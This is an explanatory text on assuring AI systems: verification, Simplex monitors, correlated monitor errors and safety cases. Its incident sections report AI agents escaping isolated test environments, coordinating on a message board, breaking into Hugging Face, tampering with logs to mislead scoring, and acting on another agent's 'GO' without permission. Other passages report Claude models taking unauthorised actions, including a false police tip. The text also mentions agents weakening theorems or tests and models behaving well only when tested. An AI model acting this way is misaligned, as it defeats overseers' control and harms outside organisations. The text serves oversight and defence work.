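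Suppose a tiny network with two neurons sets the delivery robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance d to an obstacle, in metres:

speed = max(0, 2d − 1) − max(0, d − 0.5)

The speed must never exceed 0.6 when d is between 0 and 1. A quick method finds the range of each part separately. The first part is between 0 and 1 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so this method shows only that the speed can't exceed 1, which doesn't prove the requirement. But the two parts can't take those extreme values at the same distance. If d is below 0.5, both are zero and the robot stands still. From 0.5 upwards, the speed is (2d − 1) − (d − 0.5) = d − 0.5, which is at most 0.5, so the requirement holds over the whole range.

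This proof was easy because there were only two cases. Each neuron of this type can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10^90.

*Reluplex*, published by Katz, Barrett and colleagues in 2017, was a landmark in the size of network that could be verified. They studied 45 experimental networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible advisories, such as a strong left turn. The method split neurons into cases only when it had to. It proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found that one network violated a different requirement. The researchers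 proved that the general problem of verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Tools have improved much since then. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The task is to prove that limited changes to the pixels of particular photographs cannot change the classifier's answer. Zheng and colleagues describe current methods as practical for many of the networks that vehicles use for control and perception. Researchers have also verified a learned controller for emergency braking together with a mathematical model of the car, so the result covers the car's behaviour as well as the network's output.

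### Why this doesn't reach frontier models

Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as VGG-16. Its attention layers also multiply variables together, which is harder to analyse than neurons that switch on or off. An agent runs the network thousands of times in one job, and each run can change the input to the next.

Even a much faster verifier would need a specification. The aircraft networks had five inputs with physical units, so engineers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of numbers, but nobody can write "a child is partly hidden behind a parked car" as ranges of pixel values. Researchers often prove a substitute property, for example that changing each pixel by up to 1 per cent never changes the answer. This guarantee covers one photograph and its near copies, but not the same child in a different pose. If the answer for the original photograph was wrong, the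 guarantee means that the answers for the near copies are wrong too.

Zheng and colleagues therefore advise against trying to prove a whole foundation model correct. They would use proof where correctness has a precise definition, such as in the contracts and monitors around the model or in programs the model writes.

### Proving what the model writes

A proof about a program doesn't depend on who wrote the program or the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while looking for a proof, because a proof checker will reject every invalid attempt. The checker is a small program that people can examine thoroughly, so engineers can trust the result without trusting the model.

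The obstacle used to be the amount of work involved. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems in this way, but that even experts find it slow and error-prone. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

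In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reports that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first.

A small example shows what such a proof involves. Suppose the robot's software copies a door code into a space of 16 bytes. If it copies everything it receives, a 17th byte overwrites whatever is next in memory, which can crash the robot or give an attacker control of it. A repaired version starts with i = 0. While i is less than both 16 and the length of the message, it copies byte i to position i in the space and adds 1 to i. Since i starts at 0 and only increases, it is never negative, and the program copies a byte only when i is below 16, so every copied byte lands inside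 the space. For messages of up to 1,000 bytes, this short argument covers about 10^2408 possible inputs.

One of the Claude proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover other programs or larger inputs.

| Condition | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Errors that occur when two parts of a program use the same memory at once |
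| Test programs | Other programs that call the library differently |
| RISC-V chips | The same library built for another type of chip |
| No memory error | Wrong results, such as a door code copied backwards |
| Input up to a set size | Longer inputs |

The proof also assumes that its mathematical description of the chip matches the real chip. Within those limits, it is much stronger than any number of passed tests because it covers every input.

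Someone still has to check that the theorem states the intended property. An agent that is allowed to edit the theorem can make its job easier by weakening it, much as a coding agent can change the expected answer in a test. People should therefore write the theorem themselves, or at least read it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

This makes proof very useful for coding agents, but most of what a robot's model outputs has no theorem to check. Nobody can state in mathematics which door a customer would prefer. Even where a formula exists, proving that a program computes it doesn't show that the program's inputs are accurate. Claude could prove that the stopping-distance program returns v²/2a for every speed v and braking rate a. At a speed of 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the program returns 2 metres. If wet leaves halve the braking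 rate and nobody updates a, the verified program still returns 2 metres, although the robot needs 4.

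## Can the surrounding system make up for an unverified model?

Nobody can verify a frontier model, but engineers may not have to if a smaller part of the system can keep the model's mistakes from doing harm. Control engineers have long used a design called Simplex for this purpose. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple one takes over when necessary. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

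### A car that brakes in time

A Simplex system has four parts.

| Part | Job | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Capable controller | Runs the system normally, although nobody has verified it | A foundation model that chooses the car's path |
| Runtime monitor | Checks the system while it runs | Software that measures the car's speed and the gap ahead |
| Safe controller | Does something simple that engineers have verified | Full braking in a straight line |
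| Switching rule | Sets when the safe controller takes over | A minimum gap for each speed |

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. With speed v, delay t and braking rate a, the car needs

vt + v²/2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

If the monitor waits until the gap is 40 metres to switch control, the car will hit the obstacle even if the safe controller works perfectly. The rule must therefore switch control before the gap falls below 43.3 metres plus a margin. A margin of 5 metres makes the limit 48.3 metres. If the monitor measures the gap ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between readings, and the margin must also cover that distance.

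The rule stops the car no matter why the model failed to brake, whether it misread the scene or followed a malicious sign. The safety argument depends on the sensors, the brakes and a line of arithmetic, so the company can replace the model without redoing the argument. However, the argument covers only collisions with things ahead, and the car could still drive to the wrong town or block an ambulance.

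A shield is less drastic than switching to full braking because it blocks or changes single actions and leaves the model in charge of the rest. Suppose the delivery robot has the same half-second delay and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second. If someone is standing 1 metre ahead, a shield can cut the robot's speed to 1 metre per second while the model keeps choosing the route.

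A monitor can use real-time reachability, a method that computes every state the vehicle could reach in the next few moments and checks whether any of them is unsafe. The calculation has to finish before the vehicle reaches those states. Moving obstacles make it harder, because the monitor also has to allow for where they might go.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a way to build Simplex into systems that use foundation models. Its three "pillars" produce evidence and safeguards before the system runs, and a runtime layer applies them.

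| Part of the stack | What it supplies | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models as assistants | An explicit description of the surroundings, and proposed plans | "Person 3 metres ahead, walking left", and a suggested route |
| Testing | Known failures, and the thresholds at which the monitor should act | Reports of pedestrians become unreliable in heavy rain |
| Verification | Proved properties, monitor rules and limits on actions | The robot must always be able to stop within the gap ahead |
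| Runtime assurance | A Simplex system that enforces the limits | The robot slows down or stops |

A symbolic world model describes the surroundings by listing objects, their positions and how they relate to each other, in a form that ordinary software can read. A monitor needs such a list to apply a rule like "keep a safe distance from people".

Zheng and colleagues conclude that "assurance does not require complete verification of the foundation model itself". Their design separates capability from authority. The model can propose anything, but its proposals reach the motors only while the monitored conditions hold. This puts the model at level 3, planning under checks, on the scale of dependence.

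Foundation models can also help build the safeguards, for instance by turning a traffic regulation into a draft monitor rule. A separate tool then has to check the draft, because a rule can be logically valid and still omit an exception in the regulation. The stack would also reduce the work of upgrading the model, which matters when the leading models change every few months. If a new model demonstrably meets the same requirements at its interface with the rest of the system, engineers need to re-examine only the parts that the change affects.

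The stack is a research agenda, though, and Zheng and colleagues report no complete system built this way and no failure rates for one. Some parts have good precedents, such as the verified emergency-braking controller. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish a proved limit from a threshold that engineers set by testing. Engineers may be able to prove that the robot stops whenever its uncertainty about a pedestrian exceeds 30 per cent, but they can only judge whether 30 per cent is the right number by testing.

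### When the monitor has the wrong picture

The monitor needs accurate information about the world to make good decisions. If the sensor on the car with the 48.3-metre limit reports every gap as 20 per cent longer than it is, the real gap is only 40.3 metres when the reported gap reaches the limit, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. If the sensor misses the obstacle, the monitor never intervenes and the car hits it at 20 metres per second.

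The safe controller depends on an accurate braking rate, as the verified stopping-distance program did. If a wet road halves the rate, the car starts braking at 48.3 metres as planned and hits the obstacle at 13 metres per second.

Zheng and colleagues treat this as one of the main unsolved problems. If the perception model leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the software that uses it can work perfectly and still treat the road as empty. They recommend that each report state its uncertainty, so that the monitor can respond to high uncertainty before any rule is broken. But this doesn't help when the model confidently misses a pedestrian, because there is no report to attach an uncertainty to.

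A better remedy for that case is a monitor that doesn't use the model's perception. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest solid object without identifying it, which is enough for the braking rule. This works because the braking rule is crude. A rule about giving way to a worker's hand signals would need a monitor that can recognise them, probably another large neural network.

Restricting the model also makes it less useful. A robot that needs 3 metres of clear space to travel at full speed will rarely do so on a crowded pavement. It also has to come within arm's reach of the customer to hand over a parcel, so the distance rule needs an exception, and the monitor has to distinguish the customer from a passer-by. The monitor was meant to be simple, but it needs more judgment as the company allows more useful behaviour.

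How good this trade-off is depends on the task. Keeping a safe braking distance restricts a car very little on a clear road and prevents many of the worst accidents. But few simple rules would let a household robot pour boiling water while preventing it from scalding someone.

### Software agents have no brake pedal

Stopping is usually safe for a slow robot on a pavement, though not for one on a level crossing. A safe equivalent for a software agent is harder to identify. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database by copying each one and deleting the original. If a monitor stops it halfway, half the records are in each place and neither database works properly. Programmers can avoid this by grouping the changes into a transaction, which the database either completes in full or cancels. But they have to build that in beforehand, and it works only for changes inside the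 database.

Other actions have no way back.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | When a check has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file in a sandbox | Yes, by restoring a saved copy | Before or after |
| Changing a live database | Often, but other programs may already have used the wrong data | Preferably before |
| Paying a supplier | Only if the bank or the supplier cooperates | Before |
| Sending an email or publishing private data | No, because people may already have read or copied it | Before |

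For the last two rows, a monitor that switches to a safe controller after the event is useless, but a shield still works because the scaffold can hold the payment or email until a person or another program has checked it. This delays the action, and people who have to approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them.

The larger difficulty is deciding what to block. A formula from physics can measure how close the car is to a collision, but no such formula exists for how close an agent is to leaking a secret. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a choice between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement with limited scope. For example, a file permission is strict but covers only files, while a second model that judges whether each action is "within the task" covers nearly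 everything but makes mistakes.

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that software built on foundation models should borrow robot designers' practice of putting a supervisor outside the main controller. In their system, one model proposes a reply and an observer checks it against stated limits. The observer can block the reply, ask for another or redirect the conversation. It considers the whole conversation, since a series of acceptable replies can still drift towards medical advice, for example. The team applied the system to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They do not offer a formal guarantee, because the observer has to estimate people's states and nobody can define social norms exactly.

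Simplex also assumes that the capable controller can't interfere with the monitor. This assumption is easy to overlook in a car, where the steering model has no means of rewriting the braking software. But a coding agent with a terminal may be able to alter the program that checks it, or the logs that program reads. The monitor therefore needs a boundary that holds even when the agent is good at breaking into computers. Events in 2026 tested several such boundaries.

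### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability on 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got past both restrictions, shared their findings on a message board, and searched other organisations' systems for help with the tasks. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

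*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 700 agents that joined the attack, which grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the test. The agents also tried to tamper with logs to mislead the scoring system, so the assumption that a controller will not interfere with its monitor did not hold.

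OpenAI's account describes failures in three layers. The company had tested the isolated environments, but they had flaws it didn't know about. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. People also failed to respond sufficiently to early warnings. One internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it were unaware of the message board's significance, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

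According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so it could perform much worse on a different kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions. The surrounding system can therefore greatly reduce how often a model misbehaves, but this is weaker protection than the car's braking rule, which doesn't depend on how often the model makes a mistake.

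Some agents refused to take part after reading the message board. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This exchange matters for any company that relies on its agents to check each other, because the agent accepted another agent's message in place of the missing permission.

### Other boundaries that failed

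*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes simpler failures in four evaluations where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave the environment real internet access. Anthropic didn't find one of the incidents, from January, until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a group of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

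The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in tests that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). No technical barrier separated the simulated network from the real internet, and the only boundary was the intended scope of the task.

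The October account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behaviour, some of it on US government websites. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on a web tool, all without permission. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune reported that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but no safe controller could have reversed its submission.

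A company can't use these cases to estimate how often its own agents will cross a boundary. Most came from hacking tests with safeguards deliberately switched off, and OpenAI's involved tasks that may have had no solution. But they do show that isolation can fail because of an unknown flaw, a wrong setting or a boundary that existed only in the instructions, and the last two don't require great skill from the model.

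### What the companies changed

While rebuilding its safeguards, OpenAI stopped some work, including reinforcement learning on models intended for release, which it paused for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation and multi-stage monitoring. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

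Delay matters here for the same reason as in the braking example. The August system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 360 in that hour, and 700 such agents could issue about 250,000.

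OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors found that a research model had limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now trains these models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of the isolated environments. If a research model does reach the internet, the system pauses the work automatically. A separate control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, and output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

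That last feature is sound Simplex engineering, because a broken monitor stops the system instead of letting it run unsupervised. The September incident also gives modest support for using layers, since the isolation failed again but this time a monitor was running and people acted on it. OpenAI does not claim that its isolated environments are impossible to breach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also introduced safety cases, which the next section covers.

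Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects any of these, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

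Blocking an action beforehand is the right approach where nobody can undo it, but this shield is itself a learned classifier with an unknown miss rate. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That limits how far the Simplex argument applies, because a barrier against intrusion gets weaker as the model behind it gets better at intrusion. A braking rule works as well as before when a company installs a better driving model, since the laws of motion don't change.

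### Two checks are not always better than one

Since any single check can miss something, companies use several. How much this helps depends on whether the checks miss the same things. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 dangerous actions. Now suppose that a share s of each monitor's misses has a common cause that defeats both at once, such as glare on a camera they both use. If p is the miss rate of each monitor, the probability that both miss is approximately

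sp + ((1 − s)p)²

With s at 20 per cent, this is 0.002 + 0.008² = 0.00206, or about once in 480.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| 20% | About 1 in 480 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Even a 1 per cent overlap doubles the joint failure rate. Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. With a 20 per cent overlap, a third monitor with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate only from once in 480 to once in 500, whereas three independent monitors would all miss only once in a million.

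Software engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million test inputs. The versions were very reliable individually, but the programmers had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would have produced.

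AI models have more in common than those programmers did, since they learn from overlapping text and sometimes from each other's outputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The shared failures in *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern.

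*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. A monitor built on the same foundation model as the agent it checks is therefore a poor choice for catching errors of understanding. It may still catch a lapse that the agent would identify as wrong if prompted.

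None of this research isolates training data as the cause, because nearly all large models share much of their data and many of their training methods. The studies also mostly use test questions, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often two robot monitors would miss the same child. But the evidence for shared errors is consistent enough that a company should assume some overlap until it has measured it.

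Checks that work on different principles should have fewer failures in common. A laser scanner can detect the metal frame of a glass-fronted cabinet in the dark, when two camera-based models would both miss it. A persuasive email has no effect on a spending limit written in ordinary code. But fog can impair both the scanner and the camera, and checks that work differently can still enforce the same mistaken requirement.

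The company also has to test the monitors together on the same dangerous situations, because testing each one separately and multiplying the results can't prove the joint rate. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30,000 such situations without a joint miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 gets past both monitors.

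## What would a safety case for such a system have to argue?

A safety case combines partial evidence from tests, proofs, interpretability and monitors into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries from aerospace to healthcare have since adopted them.

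### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot never exceeds six kilometres per hour". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as speed records from 200 hours of driving. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Here the argument needs more support, because 200 hours of records can't establish "never". Adding that the motors lack the power to go any faster would help, although the robot might still exceed the limit downhill.

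Lee and colleagues use this three-part structure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists the objectives the system has to meet and the scope within which the case holds. The objectives give "acceptably safe" a definite meaning, and stating the scope makes people less likely to rely on the case for uses it was not meant to cover.

### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose the delivery company wants a coding agent to repair failing tests in the robot's software. The agent uses a frontier model that an outside supplier hosts. The company's top claim is that this use creates no unacceptable risk of leaking customers' data or of dangerous code reaching a robot. The company sets a limit of one dangerous change per 10,000 repairs. The claim covers one version of the model, a fixed set of tools and one codebase.

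| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent can change only a copy of the code | Its tools run in a sandbox, and its account can't write to the original | Permission settings, and failed attempts by security testers to get out |
| B. The agent can't leak customers' data | The sandbox contains no such data and no passwords | A search of every file in the sandbox |
| C. Dangerous changes almost never reach a robot | An engineer reviews every change before anyone installs it | Review records, and a trial with planted faults |

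Claim B is false if the agent reads even one test file containing a real customer's address, because everything it reads goes to the model's supplier.

Claim C is the weakest because it depends on people noticing mistakes. Suppose the company secretly plants 60 dangerous faults in proposed changes and its engineers catch them all. By the 3/n rule, they could still be missing up to 5 per cent of such faults. To stay within the limit, the agent would have to propose a dangerous change in at most one repair in 500, since 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001. To support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need 1,500 repairs without a dangerous change, and someone would have to check those repairs more thoroughly than the reviewers normally do.

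The multiplication also depends on engineers spotting the agent's faults as easily as the planted ones. The agent's faults may be harder to spot, because training rewards the model for code that passes tests, so they could look more convincing than any a colleague would plant.

### Can't, prevented or won't

Most of this case rests on safeguards around the agent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls this a control argument and distinguishes it from arguments based on inability and trustworthiness.

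| Argument | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't cause the harm | Failed attempts by skilled testers with good scaffolds, many tries and fine-tuning | One success, or a new tool or technique that makes success possible |
| Control: the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it | Determined attacks on the safeguards, measured miss rates, and records that the safeguards were running | A way around them, a blind spot they share, or a response that comes too late |
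| Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but won't try to | Good behaviour in situations the model takes to be real, with supporting evidence from its reasoning and internal activity | Signs that it behaves well only when it expects a test |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the best-known inability argument, which is about hacking. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it. The first is that the system wouldn't make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

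Inability was a natural starting point in 2024 because many developers' safety policies already used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could credibly argue that a model of similar ability was unable to hack.

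As models improve, inability arguments fail first. Control arguments then become harder to support, because a more capable model may get around its safeguards. Developers will have to rely more on trustworthiness arguments, which currently have the weakest evidence because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A company that builds on a model can also make the whole system incapable of the harm. A robot whose model has no connection to the parcel compartment can't unlock it, however capable the model becomes.

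### Reusable templates

Safety cases take a lot of work, so engineers reuse parts of old ones. Lee and colleagues offer templates for AI systems that break a top-level claim into smaller claims, record the reasoning behind each one, and set quality criteria for the evidence.

They sort the contents into types, which can overlap. Claims can be assertions, constraints or statements about capability. Arguments can be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. Evidence can come from tests, a system's mechanism, comparisons, experts, formal methods, field use or other models. In the coding agent's case, claim A is a constraint, and the planted-fault trial is test evidence. The labels don't strengthen a case, but they can expose a mismatch, such as a capability claim that rests only on an expert's opinion.

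Lee and colleagues also combine the templates into four patterns for problems that come up repeatedly with AI.

| Problem | What the pattern deals with | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Testers discover abilities after training | Revising the claims as evaluation goes on | Testers find that the agent can write working attacks, so claim A needs stronger evidence |
| No agreed right answer exists | Comparing the risk with that of an existing alternative | The agent's repairs cause no more faults than the engineers' own |
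| The system keeps changing | Managing updates and redeployment | The company repeats some tests for a new model version |
| Acceptance depends on a threshold | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable | The limit is one dangerous change per 10,000 repairs |

The comparative pattern is the easiest to misuse. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, where experts can reasonably disagree about which bid is best. Suppose two human assessors agree on 80 per cent of bids, and the system agrees with each of them just as often. By that measure the system is no worse than a person, but it could still favour the same unsuitable bidder every time. A comparison therefore needs a stated limit on the difference between the system and human assessors, and a check for harms it does not measure.

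### A car that must refuse some instructions

Yu and colleagues wrote safety case patterns for vision-language-action driving systems and tried them on SimLingo, the research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. They began with a standard automotive hazard analysis of what happens when a function of the car fails in a particular situation. They listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

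Standard hazard analysis considers only what can go wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", the expected results of following a safe instruction. They derived two patterns from both kinds of event, which divide the argument by the driving situations where an instruction might arrive.

- *Reject Instruction* supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions.
- *Accept Adequate Instructions* supports the claim that it follows safe ones.

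The safety case has to argue that the system both rejects unsafe instructions and follows safe ones. A car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim but never take anyone anywhere. The SimLingo paper explains that the model has to follow safe instructions to reach its destination in the simulator without collecting too many penalty points.

An algorithm then builds the full case. It starts from the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies the patterns, and divides the claims into smaller ones until the system's documents can supply evidence for each. The stated context includes the simulator, a single camera, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.

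This structure is useful, but the hardest part is supplying the evidence. Someone has to label each combination of instruction and scene as safe or dangerous, and nine situations don't cover everything a passenger might say or everywhere they might say it. The researchers plan to extend the patterns to ambiguous and hostile instructions. Until then, such a case supports a claim about ordinary instructions in CARLA but provides very little evidence about real streets.

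### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

A safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, but the people who rely on it also need to know how confident they can be. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires engineers to look for *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt part of the case. One defeater for the planted-fault trial is that the engineers may have known about it and read more carefully than usual. The company could refute this by showing that nobody told them, or it could run a new trial. If some doubt remains, the company has to record it as a residual risk and justify accepting it.

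Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the hacking template. They recommend bringing in outsiders specifically to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

They also tried to calculate an overall level of confidence. If a conclusion needs n parts to be true and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each part is true, there are two simple ways to combine them:

product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

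sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Multiplying the confidence in each part assumes that the doubts are independent, while subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100 per cent gives a lower limit on overall confidence even if they are related. The researchers used a fragment of the case with seven parts. At 95 per cent confidence in each part, the first method gives 70 per cent overall and the second gives 65. Reaching 95 per cent overall requires 99.3 per cent confidence in every part by either method. A case with 50 parts would need about 99.9 per cent in each.

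The calculation is still useful for deciding what to work on. Suppose the delivery company is 99 per cent confident in claim A, 98 per cent in B and 85 per cent in C, which gives a product of 82 per cent. Making A and B certain would raise the product only to 85 per cent, while increasing confidence in C to 95 per cent would raise it to 92 per cent. Barrett and colleagues would also consider how likely each defeater is to be right, whether it breaks the logic of the argument, and how much work resolving it would take.

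Separate arguments for the same claim can strengthen a safety case. If two independent arguments would each be enough to support the claim, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is sound. But the gain is much smaller if both rest on the same set of tests.

The individual probabilities are the least reliable part. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who estimate the numbers, so that anyone can rerun the process. This is an improvement on one engineer's private guess, but language models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. The researchers found it hard to produce credible numbers and valued the process mainly because it improves the case. They also point out that standards for cars and aircraft software set out how much assurance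 work a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI has no such standard.

### Have frontier safety cases lost touch with safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the method. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". In most frontier work, researchers assess only whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

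A frontier developer could record similar decisions. It could remove material about weapons from the training data and explain the choice. Before building a new kind of model, it could consider whether people will still be able to read the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. For example, the hacking template supports its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but does not explain why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

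Other critics doubt that safety cases are a good idea at all. Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues, who discuss both objections, reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout a system's life, including after release. This answers Bowen's objection better than Greenblatt's. A company that must argue its own product is safe still has a motive to select favourable evidence, however long it maintains the case, which is a good reason to involve outside challengers.

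Frontier researchers have a partial reply to the York criticism. Some of the work it covers does mention earlier stages, and one influential framework deliberately focused on deployment but noted that developers could adapt it to training. Lee and colleagues give a deeper reason for the difference. Because developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, they describe a shift from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour.

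Developers could document their training decisions much better, and the York researchers are right to expect it. But even a complete record would leave frontier safety cases heavily dependent on tests, because nobody can yet use a training record to explain why a model refuses a dangerous request, in the way an engineer can use a jet engine's design to explain why a blade survives hitting a bird.

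### After an update or a new tool

The coding agent's safety case covers one version of the system. The supplier can change the system by updating the model, and users can change it by connecting a new tool.

| Claim | The supplier updates the model | A user lets the agent read customers' bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| A. Only a copy of the code | Repeat the escape tests, since the new model may be better at getting out | Still holds if the new tool can't write anything |
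| B. No leak of customers' data | Still holds, because the data aren't there | Fails, because the reports contain names and addresses |
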